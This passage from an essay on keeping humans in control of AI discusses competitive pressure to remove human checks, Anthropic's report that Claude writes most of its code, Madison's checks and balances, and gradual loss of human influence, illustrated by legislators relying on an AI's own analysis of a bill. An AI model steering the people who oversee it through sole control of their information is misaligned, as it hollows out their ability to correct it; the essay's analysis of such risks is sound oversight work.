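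Amodei's comment on weapons applies the same logic to countries, because it makes keeping people in control depend on what an adversary does. AI companies are already under this pressure. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. The company's engineers can still reject any of it, but they would probably fall behind if they went back to writing most of it themselves. Nobody can read that much code as carefully as they could when people wrote it all.

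*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with James Madison's 1788 doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who wanted more power. Madison's remedy was to give the officials in each branch of government the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. Competition threatens the motive first in firms, where a rival can win customers by removing a human check. A parliament has no rival that can pass its country's laws, so its veto should last longer, though an arms race could put it under similar pressure.

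The means to resist may disappear less noticeably, as part of the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose members of parliament kept every formal power over the pension bill but got their cost estimates, legal advice and summaries of public opinion from the AI that had drafted it. They could still vote no, but they would have no independent grounds, and their constituents would ask why they had rejected the better plan. An independent office, with different advisers and access to the original data, would give them grounds to use the veto when they needed it.
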